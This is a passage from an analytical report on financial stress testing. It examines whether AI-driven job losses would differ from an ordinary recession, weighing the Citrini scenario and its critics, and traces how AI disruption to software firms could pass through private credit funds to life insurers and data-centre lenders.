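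Supervisors can update this measure every day from public data, without sending banks a questionnaire. It also reflects investors' views about how much a bank has hedged and how easily it could cut its exposure, which a test that assumes a fixed balance sheet leaves out. But it only detects risks that investors have noticed. Fossil fuel shares also move for reasons unrelated to climate policy. They fell in early 2020 mainly because the pandemic reduced demand for oil, so a beta estimated from that period may partly measure banks' exposure to oil prices. And the method needs a share price, which mutual lenders and most private credit funds do not have. CRISK is most useful as a check on a supervisor's own estimates, especially when the two disagree.

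### Lessons for any new risk

Supervisors should run a new scenario with and without a recession, and publish both results. If most of the loss appears only with the recession, they need to find out whether the new risk could cause one before spending years refining estimates for each industry.

They also need a measure of exposure that picks out a minority of borrowers. The ECB's list of 22 high-emission industries was too broad to do this. Those industries accounted for more than 60% of the interest that banks earned from companies, but they also made up about 54% of the EU economy and included shops and property companies. The industries with the highest emissions relative to revenue brought in only 21% of the income the banks reported from all 22. An equally broad list of industries exposed to another technology would be just as uninformative.

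Asking several lenders about the same borrowers takes little effort and shows how much they are guessing. A tenfold disagreement is a good reason to keep the results out of capital requirements, as the Bank of England and the ECB did. Supervisors could repeat the comparison in later years. If the estimates converged, lenders might have learned something, or they might all be using the same vendor's model.

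Scenario designers should avoid relying on a single study for an important number, and should be able to replace that number quickly. The NGFS revises its long-term scenarios every two years, according to *NGFS VI*, a page from PIK, the research institute where the retracted paper's authors work. That schedule left a discredited estimate in the standard scenarios for a year after the retraction. Altiorem's *Recalibrating climate risk* summarises a proposal to publish damage estimates as ranges, such as 44% to 88% at 3°C of warming, instead of single figures. A bank could not use a range that wide to decide how much capital to hold, but the range would stop it from treating one paper's estimate as settled.

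Supervisors should also decide early which facts about borrowers they want lenders to collect, because lenders can start gathering them before anyone has agreed on a scenario.

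## Whether AI job losses would differ from an ordinary recession

In an ordinary recession, companies lay off workers, some of those workers fall behind on their debts, and the central bank cuts interest rates. Within a few years, most of these workers have found similar work and are paying their debts again. Existing stress tests model this sequence fairly well. A separate AI exercise is worthwhile only if AI job losses would follow a different course and the difference would change how many loans go bad.

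People who expect AI job losses to differ from an ordinary recession argue that output would rise while wages fell, that well-paid workers would lose the most, and that their jobs would not come back. They also argue that central banks could cut interest rates but could not restore the lost occupations, and that tax revenue would fall as the cost of supporting people rose.

### The Citrini scenario

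All five claims appear in *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence*, an essay that the investment research firm Citrini Research published on 22 February 2026. The essay, widely known as "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", is written as a financial memo dated 30 June 2028. Citrini called it "a scenario, not a prediction" and was certain that some of its events would never happen.

As the imaginary memo opens, US unemployment has just reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index is 38% below its October 2026 peak. The trouble began with coding agents, AI programs that write software with little supervision. They became good enough that a company paying $500,000 a year for a software product could consider building its own, so it demanded a discount. Software companies also charged per user, so a customer that laid off 15% of its staff cancelled 15% of its licences. The software companies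 responded by cutting staff and spending part of the savings on AI, and other companies with large office payrolls did the same.

Citrini describes AI job losses as a loop with "no natural brake". It gives the example of a company that used to spend $100 million on employees and $5 million on AI, and now spends $70 million and $20 million. The company's AI budget has quadrupled, but its total costs have fallen from $105 million to $90 million, so weak sales give it no reason to stop buying AI. The workers it has dismissed spend less, so other companies sell less, cut their payrolls and buy more AI to protect their profits. The AI then improves, which makes the next round of cuts possible.

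AI agents that shop for consumers do further damage. They compare every price, so travel sites, estate agents and insurers that relied on customers to renew without looking elsewhere lose income. By the second quarter of 2027 the economy is in recession. A product manager who earned $180,000 searches for six months and ends up driving for Uber at $45,000. Thousands of others take similar jobs, which pushes down the pay of people already doing them.

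The losses then reach the financial system in three stages:

- Private credit. Private equity firms had bought software companies with borrowed money, on the assumption that subscribers would keep renewing. In 2027 these companies start to default. The largest is Zendesk, a real maker of customer service software, whose $5 billion loan falls to 58 cents on the dollar in the story.
- Life insurers. Investors in private credit funds cannot demand their money back for years, so there should be no run. But large fund managers own life insurers, and have invested policyholders' savings in the same loans. Regulators tell the insurers to hold more capital against them. The insurers must raise money or sell assets in a falling market, and shares crash in November 2027.
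- Mortgages. By June 2028 house prices have fallen over the year by 11% in San Francisco and 9% in Seattle. Borrowers with excellent credit records are falling behind, and lenders have begun to doubt the $13 trillion US mortgage market, because most of those loans depend on people keeping roughly their present income for up to 30 years.

Citrini's scenario does not include a full mortgage crisis: missed payments rise but remain well below their 2008 level. If mortgages failed on a large scale, the firm would expect shares to fall by about 57%, as they did in the financial crisis.

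Apart from its cause, the Citrini scenario looks milder than the recession in the Fed's 2026 stress test, which has larger falls in share and house prices. But it is worse in two ways that a table of peak values does not show: unemployment is still rising a year into the recession, and the people out of work are the borrowers lenders trusted most.

### How investors and economists responded

Shares fell on the Monday after Citrini published its essay. Bloomberg Government's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this was perhaps the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, wrote that the piece had "gripped Wall Street". A single day's fall shows how quickly investors can change their minds about companies whose profits have not yet changed, including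 those with loans to refinance, but it is not evidence that Citrini's economics were right.

The essay's economic idea had appeared earlier in *The recessionary pressures of generative AI* (2024), which described a threshold in the ratio of AI to labour beyond which demand falls and companies cannot sell everything they can produce.

The trading firm Citadel Securities replied within two days. Citadel Securities' *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) made four main points:

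- Nothing of the kind was visible yet. Unemployment was 4.28%, advertised vacancies for software engineers were up 11% on the year, and the share of adults who used AI at work every day was stable.
- New technologies spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again. AI that helps to improve itself will not necessarily spread through companies any faster.
- Replacing office workers would take far more computing than companies now use. Demand would push up its price, and once a task cost more by machine than by hand, companies would stop automating it.
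- Higher productivity raises real incomes. If output rises, then some kind of spending must have risen with it, because national accounts define the two as equal.

Pierre Yared, acting chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, took a similar view. He told Bloomberg that AI could either raise production, income and spending or fail to deliver on its promise, according to PYMNTS's *White House Economist Rejects AI Doomsday Fears*. He called Citrini's essay "an interesting piece of science fiction", as quoted in iTiger's *White House Economist Dismisses AI Doomsday Report as "Science Fiction"*. Bloch (2026) responded to Citrini with *The 2028 Global Intelligence Boom*, which copies the essay's format and its date of June 2028 but has unemployment at 3.1%.

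Citadel's first two points concern timing, and one has held up better than the other. Vacancy and survey data from early 2026 cannot establish what more capable systems will do later. A count of daily users can also understate use, since one person who supervises 20 agents counts as one user. Historical evidence supports the S-curve, but the curve has a steep middle section, which a stress test is meant to examine.

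The computing argument depends on the size of the initial cost gap. In Citrini's story, an agent costing $200 a month does the work of the $180,000-a-year product manager, who cost $15,000 a month. The price of computing could rise 75-fold before the manager became the cheaper option. But $200 is surely too low for someone's entire job. In a later Citadel Securities note, *The Economics of Intelligence*, Flight (2026) argued that the computing a task requires grows with the square of its complexity, which would make the hardest parts of office jobs much more expensive to automate than the easy ones.

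### Who spends what the workers lose

Citadel is right that total demand cannot collapse while measured output rises, and Yared's argument rests on the same point. But output per hour can rise while total output falls. If AI makes each hour of work 5% more productive and companies cut hours by 8%, output drops by about 3%. Citrini's recession has two quarters of falling GDP, so it breaks no accounting rule. The essay's idea of "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the statistics but never circulates, is less convincing, because a machine's output counts towards GDP only if somebody buys it or a company adds it to its inventories.

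We cannot tell from accounting alone whether people will want to buy the output, because that depends on where the lost wages go. Citrini's company saved $30 million on payroll, paid $15 million of it to AI suppliers and kept $15 million. If its workers had been spending 85 cents of each dollar they earned, their lost spending would be $25.5 million. The table shows four things that might happen to the $30 million.

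| Where the $30 million goes | New spending | Net change in spending |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders receive it all and spend 15% | $4.5 million | −$21 million |
| Shareholders receive it all and spend 35% | $10.5 million | −$15 million |
| AI suppliers spend their half on chips, power and buildings; shareholders spend 35% of the rest | $20.25 million | −$5.25 million |
| AI suppliers do the same; customers receive the rest as lower prices and spend 85% of it | $27.75 million | +$2.25 million |

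The example covers only the first round of spending and leaves out taxes, benefits and imports. Even so, demand can fall sharply or rise slightly with the same technology and number of redundancies, depending on how much AI suppliers invest and whether competition forces companies to pass their savings on to customers.

Capital Economics, a research consultancy, reached much the same view. When AI agents take business from travel agencies and insurance companies, those firms have less to spend and their former customers have more. The danger arises if a few technology companies collect the gains as profit and save them.

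The two sides disagree about investment more over its size than over theory. In Citrini's scenario, the largest data-centre companies spend $150 billion to $200 billion a quarter in 2028, or $600 billion to $800 billion a year. Citadel put AI investment at $650 billion in early 2026. So in the scenario, companies have several times as much to spend on AI, but AI suppliers build little more than they do now. If the suppliers' investment had grown with their sales, much of the missing demand would have come back.

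Citadel overstates what a slump requires. It says a sustained fall in demand requires faster AI adoption, near-total replacement of labour, no government response, negligible investment and unlimited computing. All five may be necessary for a permanent fall, but banks can fail in a slump that lasts two years, and American consumption fell by only about 5% in the recession of 2007 to 2009.

Neither rebuttal addresses the risk to lenders that some borrowers will default even if the economy grows. In the last row of the table, the economy grows and total demand is not a concern, but the dismissed workers have still lost $30 million. The shareholders and customers who gained that money will not use it to pay the workers' mortgages. Yared contrasts AI that raises incomes with AI that disappoints, but omits the case where AI raises average income and some borrowers still cannot repay their loans.

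In the European climate analysis of 2024, the transition alone caused much smaller losses than the transition combined with a downturn. If the same holds for AI, most of the risk to banks is in the upper rows of the table, which combine displaced workers with a weak economy.

### A model of the spiral

*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026), dated 11 March 2026, puts the loop into equations. Chen, an engineer at New York University, describes the work as a stress test, not a forecast. In the model, the economy is a list of tasks, and companies assign each one to a person or to AI, whichever is cheaper. Chen assumes that AI can eventually do 40% to 80% of the tasks, but that companies adopt it along an S-curve and never automate more than 80% of what is technically possible. At the midpoint of the range, 60%, AI ends up with 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of all tasks.

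The variable to watch is labour's share of national income, which starts at 56%. In words, the central equation is:

change in labour's share = − (adoption × substitution) − (feedback × shortfall in demand) + new tasks for people

The first term is direct replacement. The second is Citrini's loop, in which companies that sell less than they expected automate faster. The third is the creation of new kinds of work, which past technologies produced about as fast as they destroyed old ones. In Chen's model, labour's share does not fall if new tasks appear fast enough. If they appear somewhat more slowly, it falls and settles at a lower level. If AI improves faster than a critical rate, the feedback drives labour's share towards zero unless governments intervene.

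Chen strengthens the loop by assuming that people spend 85% of wages but only 15% of income from capital. Chen cites estimates of 30% to 40% for the latter and acknowledges that using the lower figure makes the results more severe. If labour's share dropped by ten percentage points, as in the Citrini scenario, consumption would fall by 7% of GDP under Chen's assumption, compared with 5% if people spent 35% of income from capital.

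The simulations assume AI improves by 5%, 20% or 40% a year. At 5%, the economy adjusts gradually. At 20%, consumption is 5% to 12% lower after ten years, and at 40% it is 15% to 30% lower. A 12% fall would be more than twice the fall during the financial crisis, but households and lenders would have ten years to adapt instead of 18 months.

Chen also ran the model 2,000 times with randomly chosen parameters. In the median run, new tasks absorbed the displaced workers. In about 14% of runs, demand fell short by more than 30%. That 14% depends on the ranges from which Chen drew the parameters, so it is not the probability of a crisis. Wider ranges for the speed of AI would have produced more shortfalls this large.

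The condition for runaway displacement is the weakest part of the March 2026 version. Before allowing for new tasks, the critical speed is:

g* = (1 − βc) / (βc) × f′

Here β is the strength of the feedback (0.30), c is the share of wages that people spend (0.85) and f′ is the sensitivity of substitution to AI's progress (0.15). With these values g* is about 44% a year, and new tasks would raise it further. None of the three simulated speeds reaches that level, yet Chen presents the 40% case as a runaway outcome. In the accompanying proof, stronger feedback makes the economy more stable, the reverse of the paper's argument. A supervisor could use the model to identify which assumptions matter, but should not rely on its tipping point.

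### Which workers, and whether they recover

Citrini and Chen both rely on the fact that high earners do much of the spending. According to Chen, the best-paid fifth of Americans account for 47% to 65% of consumption. Household surveys give about 47% to 50%, while methods that reconcile the surveys with wealth data and the national accounts give 59% to 65%. If this group lost 10% of its income and cut its spending in proportion, total consumption would fall by 4.7% to 6.5%.

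Professionals who lost their jobs probably would not cut their spending in proportion to their lost income, at least at first. Even in Citrini's scenario, they live on savings for two or three quarters before cutting back. Many shareholders are also in the top fifth by income, so dividends would return some of the lost wages to that group, though not to the same households.

It is also uncertain whether well-paid workers would lose the most. *Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey study (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), estimated that more than 70% of employment in declining occupations is in the two lowest-paid fifths of the workforce, mostly in office support, retail and transport. About 60% of the growth would be in the two best-paid fifths. If McKinsey is right, the losses would show up first in credit cards and car loans, where lenders already expect heavy losses in a recession, whereas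 if Citrini is right, they would show up in large mortgages, where lenders expect very few. Labour economists have not settled which workers would be hit hardest, so an exercise that tested only one of these patterns could miss the loans that actually default.

The McKinsey study is also relevant to the claim that the jobs will not return. It suggests that the American economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. But about 11 million workers might have to change occupation, and only around one in seven of them could do so with little or no retraining. Total employment can therefore recover while a particular borrower's income does not. Lenders need to know what a laid-off accountant will earn in the next job, which they can't learn from a forecast of total employment.

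Chen calculates how a lasting pay cut affects the risk of default. A borrower whose income is 1.5 times their debt payments has a 2.1% chance of defaulting in a year. A 20% pay cut raises it to 18.1%, and a 30% cut to 40.3%. The steep rise is plausible, but Chen calls this a prime borrower, which is odd for someone whose debt payments already take two-thirds of their income. If debt payments took 40% of income, the same formula would put the risk after a 30% cut at only about 0.3%. That is too low, because the formula leaves out food, fuel and every other bill. A credible test would need real data on what households have left each month after paying all their bills.

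### Interest rates, prices and taxes

Interest rate cuts have never restored particular occupations, so Citrini is right that a central bank could cut rates to zero without bringing back the product manager's job. Cuts encourage people to borrow and spend, and companies somewhere hire workers to meet the demand. If companies meet that demand with more AI instead, each cut will create fewer jobs than it used to.

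The economists Fornaro and Wolf identify two further limits on central banks. In the short run, AI worsens the trade-off between inflation and employment. Later, weak demand lowers the interest rate needed for full employment, and central banks may be unable to reach it because rates cannot fall much below zero. Fornaro and Wolf suggest employment subsidies and labour tax cuts. Lenzu, an economist at New York University, adds that AI may change how inflation and economic activity behave, so central banks may have to interpret their usual indicators differently.

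For a stress test, the direction of interest rates matters more than whether rate cuts succeed. In the Citrini scenario, the yield on ten-year US government bonds falls from 4.3% to 3.2%, much as it would in an ordinary recession, and companies with variable-rate loans get some relief. A test that assumed this fall would miss the surge in rates that Korinek expects.

Falling prices would also help consumers more than lenders. Suppose a household earns $6,000 a month, pays $2,000 on its debts and spends the other $4,000. If AI reduces both its pay and the price of everything it buys by 10%, it earns $5,400 and needs $3,600 for the same purchases. Its debt payments are still $2,000, so it is $200 short even though its real wage has not changed. Chen recognises that falling prices could ease the crisis, but notes that a fixed mortgage payment does not fall with them.

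Tax revenue falls and benefit costs rise in every recession, so the claimed difference here is again how long this lasts. By early 2028 in the Citrini scenario, federal revenue is 12% below official projections, because the government taxes wages much more heavily than computing. Unemployment benefits are designed for people who will soon be back at work, but the people receiving them may never earn as much again. Citrini does not expect the United States to default, but in its scenario investors begin to worry about the bonds of states that depend on income tax.

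Citadel assumes that democratic governments would step in, while Citrini assumes that Congress would argue about it as the economy shrank. In Chen's simulations, with AI improving at 20% a year, large transfers within six months keep labour's share above 40%, but without any transfers it falls towards zero. Scenario designers cannot predict how governments will respond, so they should run the scenario with and without support.

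### The American labour market so far

The statistics show an unusual pattern in office work, although it is much milder than the Citrini scenario. The pattern is clearest in finance, information, and professional and business services, where output has kept growing over the past three years while employment has shrunk. In the 2010s these sectors added an average of 569,000 jobs a year. Gad Levanon, chief economist of the Burning Glass Institute, a labour research organisation, calls them the white-collar core of the economy. They produce more than 40% of American GDP with about 20% of the country's workers, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026).

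Rising output with fewer workers matches the first of the five claims, on a small scale. Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026) reports that employment in white-collar sectors fell 2% from April 2023 to mid-2026, while employment in all other sectors rose 3.7%. Sectors often shrink in a healthy economy, but white-collar sectors had usually stopped growing only in recessions.

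The newest estimate, from November 2026, comes from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if the trend of 2005 to 2019 had continued. That gap equals about two and a half years of growth at the pace of the 2010s. The researchers found that most of the missing workers had never been hired, rather than having lost jobs.

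It is unclear how much of this is due to AI. The decline began in 2023, long before the arrival of the capable coding agents that begin Citrini's story. The researchers themselves mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes. The size of the gap also depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued. However, Irwin and Brown report that entry-level jobs have become a smaller share of vacancies in industries that use AI widely. In the year to June 2026, that share was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while the share in the economy as a whole hardly changed. A general slowdown would not easily explain that difference.

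Other work suggests the same but does not settle the cause. Stanford University's economic policy institute, SIEPR, sees no "AI jobs apocalypse" but finds some evidence that AI is reducing demand for young white-collar workers. Personnel executives reported responding to AI more by merging roles and avoiding hiring than by dismissing people, while some layoffs attributed to AI seemed to have other motives, such as saving cash to invest in it. *Frozen job ladder*, from the Canadian bank RBC, finds the largest gaps in finance, insurance and information services. RBC considers it too early to blame AI, partly because productivity had recently been growing at an annual rate of 0.8%, compared with more than 3% when computers and the internet spread.

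Evidence from comparisons across occupations is weaker. Chen compared 22 broad occupational groups and found that wages grew more slowly from 2019 to 2023 in those more exposed to AI. But these groups' wages had already lagged from 2015 to 2019, before companies had the technology. Once Chen subtracted the earlier trend, the remaining effect was too imprecise to distinguish from chance. Chen also found no significant relationship between exposure and employment.

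### Why an unfilled job rarely causes a default

Layoffs and missed hires affect lenders very differently. Suppose companies dismiss 1.5 million office workers, 60% of whom have mortgages, and one in ten of those borrowers defaults. With an average debt of $300,000, the 90,000 defaults would involve $27 billion of loans, or 0.2% of the mortgage market. (The proportions and the average debt are invented.) Now suppose instead that companies never hire 1.5 million graduates. Almost none of the graduates has a mortgage, because no bank would have lent to them without the job. They may fall behind on credit cards or student loans, but existing mortgages are unaffected at first.

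The 1.5 million missing jobs are therefore weak evidence that AI is harming borrowers now, and a stress test should not count them as lost incomes. They help explain why the labour market can weaken for years while banks report few problems.

A hiring freeze makes banks more vulnerable to the next recession. If an unemployed person has a 25% chance of finding work each month, the average search lasts four months. If that chance halves, the average search lasts eight months, and savings that would have covered four run out. An ordinary number of layoffs then causes more defaults than lenders' models predict. House prices could also fall, since people who cannot start a career rarely buy a first home.

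The unemployment rate does not show how many people lose jobs, how quickly they find new ones or what the new jobs pay, so an AI scenario would need separate figures for each. The rate also leaves out graduates who give up looking for work and return to university.

Young workers have borne most of the change so far, but mid-career workers owe the largest mortgages. Experiments suggest that AI helps beginners more than experts, and Chen points out that companies might eventually use it to replace their most expensive staff. An early sign would be late payments among borrowers with excellent credit scores in cities such as San Francisco and Seattle. Chen proposes this as a test of the theory, which would be wrong about mortgages if those borrowers paid at least as reliably as similar ones elsewhere.

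## Private credit and the life insurers that fund it

AI can harm a software company's lenders before anyone loses a job, because customers only have to cancel their subscriptions, or threaten to, when a cheaper AI product appears. Many software companies borrow through private credit, meaning loans that investment funds and similar lenders make directly to companies and that do not trade on public markets. According to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* of May 2026, insurers and pension funds provided 70% of the money that investors committed to private credit funds worldwide between January 2017 and May 2026. A bad software loan could therefore harm people who rely on annuities, as in the Citrini scenario, but only after several other investors had lost money.

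### One loan, from the borrower to the annuity

A private equity firm buys a software company for £120 million. It pays £60 million itself, and the company borrows the rest from a private credit fund. Subscriptions bring in £40 million a year and costs take £30 million, which leaves earnings of £10 million before interest, tax and depreciation. (The figures are invented, but debt of six times earnings is the median that the Bank of England found in 2026 among British companies with private equity or private credit financing.)

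Then a rival AI product arrives and customers demand a 10% discount. Revenue drops by £4 million. If costs stay the same, earnings fall by 40%, to £6 million, and the 10% interest on the loan takes all of it. Buyers who would have paid twelve times earnings now offer eight times, so the company is worth £48 million. The private equity firm bears the first loss and loses its entire investment. The fund loses £12 million, a fifth of its loan.

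The fund can take over the company and sell it if the company misses a payment or cannot refinance the loan when it falls due, but lenders often prefer to wait. The Bank of England reports that some struggling borrowers have extended their loans or added unpaid interest to the debt, which is called payment in kind. A debt of £60 million grows to £72.6 million in two years if 10% annual interest is added to it, so waiting makes sense only if the company is likely to recover.

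Suppose the fund holds £1 billion of such loans. It has borrowed £300 million from a bank, sold £500 million of notes to a life insurer and raised £200 million from other investors. The other investors bear the first £200 million of losses and the insurer bears the next £500 million. The bank loses money only if the loans lose more than 70% of their value.

But the bank can force a sale much earlier. Its contract might limit its lending to 35% of the value of the fund's loans. If the loans fall in value to £800 million, the bank's £300 million is 37.5% of their value, and the fund has to repay some of it. The fund can ask its investors for £20 million in cash, but they may have to sell assets of their own to provide it. If the fund sells loans instead, it has to repay about £31 million, because selling them also reduces the total on which the 35% limit is calculated. A fund may also have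 to sell loans to repay investors who have the right to withdraw.

Many real funds are less fragile than this one. About half of the funds in the Bank of England's data appeared to have little or no borrowing secured on their assets. Funds that let investors withdraw periodically held just under a quarter of British private credit by value.

The life insurer uses the interest on its notes to pay annuities. If the notes lose value, the insurer's shareholders bear the loss first, and policyholders are at risk only after the insurer's capital has run out. In the example, a £200 million fall costs the insurer nothing, but it removes the cushion protecting the notes. A rating agency may then downgrade the notes, which raises the capital the insurer must hold and may push it to sell.

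Some companies that manage private credit funds also own life insurers. Such a company earns fees from making loans and has an insurer ready to buy the loans, which weakens its incentive to turn away a doubtful borrower.

The insurer may also pass on some of its annuities to a reinsurer, often in an offshore centre such as Bermuda. In funded reinsurance, the reinsurer receives a large upfront premium, invests it and takes over the annuity payments. Its shareholders bear the first loss if the investments fail. The reinsurer normally sets assets aside as collateral, and may have to sell other investments to top it up when prices fall. If the reinsurer collapses, the insurer receives the collateral and has to resume the payments. If the payments are worth £300 million and the collateral £260 million, the insurer is £40 million short. A shortfall is most likely if the collateral consists of private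 loans, because the same shock can ruin the reinsurer and reduce the value of its collateral.

### How large the exposures are

The first four rows of this table are ECB figures, and the last is from the Bank of England.

| Exposure | Amount | Relative size |
|---|---|---|
| US private credit market, end of 2024 | $1.4 trillion | 4.7% of US GDP |
| Private credit held by euro area insurers | €211 billion | 2.3% of their assets |
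| Private credit held by euro area pension funds | €52 billion | 1.4% of their assets |
| Euro area banks' exposure to private credit, 2024 | €62.5 billion | 0.2% of their assets, 2.5% of their equity |
| Capital of about 180 private credit funds with British loans, late 2025 | £370 billion | |

Private credit is less than half as large, relative to the economy, as the American subprime mortgage market was in 2006. That market stood at $1.5 trillion, or 10.9% of GDP. Private credit also relies less on borrowed money, and most of its investors cannot withdraw at short notice.

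The totals depend heavily on definitions. The EU's insurance regulator puts private credit at 5.1% of European insurers' assets, more than double the ECB's figure, largely because the regulator includes mortgages. Funds managed from the euro area held about €100 billion of private credit in 2025, yet funds legally based in Luxembourg alone held €365 billion at the end of 2022. A few large banks and insurers hold most of the exposure, which averages conceal.

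The software share is harder to measure. The ECB found that a high proportion of private credit deals worldwide involve information technology companies, and software is the largest part of that industry. But it sorted companies by their primary industry, so a business that sells software to hospitals might count as healthcare. A company's industry is also a poor guide to its vulnerability to AI. A company selling a payroll system that would take a customer two years to replace is a safer borrower than one selling a tool for drafting advertisements.

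American life insurers have the closest ties to private credit managers. The American insurers owned by private equity firms held more than $700 billion of investments at the end of 2024, though only part of this was private credit. Between 2014 and 2024, private equity firms took control of 37 insurers in the EU with combined assets of about €270 billion. In Britain, American private capital firms recently bought two large life insurers. The Bank of England considers British insurers' current exposures modest but expects them to grow.

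### The software scare of early 2026

Software shares weakened in early 2026 as investors began to fear that AI would make some companies' products obsolete. Investors soon asked who had lent to such companies, and many tried to withdraw money from business development companies, American funds that lend mainly to small and medium-sized firms. Unlisted funds of this kind typically offer to buy back up to 5% of their shares each quarter. If investors ask to redeem 15%, each receives a third of what they requested and has to ask again later for the rest. These caps mostly worked as intended, but the Bank of England noted that they can encourage investors to ask for their money early because they worry that they won't be able to get it later.

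A cap on withdrawals lets a fund avoid selling loans in a hurry, but a fund with more withdrawals than contributions still has less to lend when its borrowers need to refinance. Shares in the listed companies that manage private market funds also fell, because their fees depend on how much money they manage.

Investors already had reasons unrelated to AI to doubt the quality of private loans. First Brands, a maker of car parts, and Tricolor, which made car loans to people with poor credit, defaulted in autumn 2025. Market Financial Solutions, a British mortgage lender, followed in February 2026. The Bank of England found similar weaknesses in all three cases, including high debt, poor lending standards and complicated structures, which may have helped to hide alleged fraud.

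AI also can't explain much of an earlier deterioration, between 2018 and 2024, when a growing share of euro area companies with private credit earned less than they owed in interest. The ECB found the same trend among companies that borrowed through high-yield bonds and leveraged loans, which both finance riskier companies, but not among those that relied on bank loans. Private loans usually have floating interest rates, so the rise in rates after 2021 probably explains part of the difference. Whatever the cause, a software company that spends most of its earnings on interest has little room to match a competitor's price cut.

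Investors have to wait to find out whether their fears were justified. *The SaaSpocalypse shows private markets need risk models*, an article on Risk.net, says private funds report their performance only quarterly, often with a delay of up to 60 days. An investor may learn in May what a fund thought its loans were worth in December. Peter Shepard of the financial data company MSCI said investors were wondering "exactly how much bad news is coming their way".

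The pressure continued into November. The Federal Reserve's latest *Financial Stability Report* said business development companies were still limiting withdrawals and had more money flowing out than in, according to *美联储重磅报告*, a summary by the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai (樊, 2026). The Bank of England said that month that weaknesses remained in private credit and other risky credit markets.

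### Why life insurers fail more slowly than banks

Bank depositors can withdraw their money immediately without penalty. People receiving a pension annuity usually cannot cash it in, and people still saving through an annuity often pay a penalty to withdraw early. With a 7% penalty, a saver who moves $100,000 to an account paying two percentage points more would need almost four years to recover the loss. The penalty discourages savers from leaving for a better rate, but it would do less to stop someone who expected to lose 20% by staying.

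Insurers can usually hold a loan through a bad year and wait for repayment because their liabilities are long-term. For this reason, the ECB considers insurers and pension funds well placed to withstand falls in market value. Policyholders also bear part of the investment loss on some contracts, such as those whose value depends directly on a fund's performance.

In the meantime, an insurer has to meet its regulator's capital requirements. Suppose it must hold capital equal to 3% of an investment-grade loan and 12% of a riskier one (these percentages are invented). If an agency downgrades £1 billion of its loans from the safer category to the riskier, the capital required for those loans rises from £30 million to £120 million, even if every borrower is still paying. The insurer can withhold dividends or raise money from shareholders. If neither is enough, it has to sell investments, perhaps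 at the same time as other insurers with similar downgrades.

A downgrade may also come late. Many private loans have a private rating, which the agency shares with the borrower and investors but does not publish. Outsiders cannot easily challenge the rating, and no daily market price shows when it is out of date. A late downgrade gives an insurer more time, which helps if the trouble is temporary. If the trouble lasts, the insurer may write new annuities and pay dividends for a year or more based on capital it has already lost, and then receive many downgrades at once.

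The insurer in the example would therefore be unlikely to suffer a run in the first weeks of a software slump. The danger would come later, from downgrades, losses at its reinsurer and demands for cash. A five-year scenario suits these risks better than one focused on the first few months. Supervisors should also be wary of some insurers' high borrowing before any shock arrives. In the Fed's November report, leverage at the largest American life insurers remained near its historical high, according to 樊.

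### Lending for data centres

The same investors are financing AI itself. Borrowing for advanced computing exceeded $680 billion by October 2026, about five times the total for all of 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). This borrowing made up about 31% of bond issuance by investment-grade nonfinancial companies, up from less than 6% in 2023. Outstanding public debt for AI infrastructure exceeded $1.1 trillion. Nobody knows the total, because private lenders have also made large loans.

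Seven technology companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle, had more than $800 billion of debt on their balance sheets by mid-2026. They had also signed more than $1 trillion of leases that had not yet begun, and made more than $2 trillion of guarantees and other commitments. A data-centre developer with weak credit can borrow against a long lease to a creditworthy technology company. If the developer gets into financial difficulty, the technology company may have to absorb some of the loss, so its exposure is larger than its reported debt.

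Chip makers provide a similar kind of support. A young AI company might borrow to buy processors, using them as collateral, while the manufacturer guarantees that they will still be worth at least $50 million in three years. If they are then worth only $20 million, the manufacturer owes $30 million. How well this protects the lender depends on why the value fell. If newer chips have made the old ones obsolete, the manufacturer is probably thriving and can pay. If demand for AI has collapsed, the manufacturer has to honour many such guarantees just as its own sales are falling.

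The Fed found that the largest American banking groups had close to $1 trillion of exposure to companies and vehicles involved in AI finance. That figure includes lending to some of the world's strongest companies, so most of it is probably fairly safe. According to EconoTimes, high-yield bond funds, life insurers, business development companies and other private lenders hold the riskier debt and equity. Several of these also lend to software companies. In November, the ECB said that European banks have little direct exposure to a fall in AI assets but could still suffer losses through their links with non-banks.

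Private credit's share could grow quickly. The ECB cited market estimates that AI data centres will need about $3 trillion over the next few years and that private credit could supply up to 30% of it, or about $900 billion. That is nearly two-thirds the size of the American private credit market in 2024.

### What supervisors have changed

British regulators have gone furthest on funded reinsurance. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, reviewed its rules and concluded they did not properly reflect the risks. An insurer could face different capital requirements for funded reinsurance and for other investments with much the same economic risk. In April 2026 the regulator published proposals to make sure insurers hold enough capital against these deals.

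Other British reforms encourage insurers to buy more private credit, because the government wants long-term savings to finance economic growth. They include changes to the matching adjustment, a rule that lets an insurer count as capital today part of the extra return it expects from holding long-term assets until they mature. This is reasonable if the loans perform as expected, but if AI permanently reduces the borrowers' income, the insurer will have less capital than it thought.

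Most other work has focused on finding out who owes what to whom. In a May 2026 report on private credit, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among major economies, proposed mapping the market and filling gaps in the data. The ECB has called for a common international definition of private credit and better sharing of existing data within the EU. The Bank of England also included lending to funds in its main stress test of British banks.

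These measures would be useful whatever caused the next wave of defaults, and they do not require supervisors to predict which software companies will survive. Any AI scenario would also need a map of the loans. But a map does not show how lenders would behave when many borrowers weakened together, which the Bank of England's exercise examines.

### The Bank of England's private markets exercise

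The Bank's exercise has 46 participants, including 17 managers of private equity and private credit funds. These managers account for about half of recent private credit activity in Britain and a third of leveraged buyouts. As a first step, the Bank collected their data on more than 520 companies with combined revenue of over £230 billion. Only about 5% of the companies' private credit was due for repayment by the end of 2027, but half was due by 2030, within the exercise's five-year scenario.

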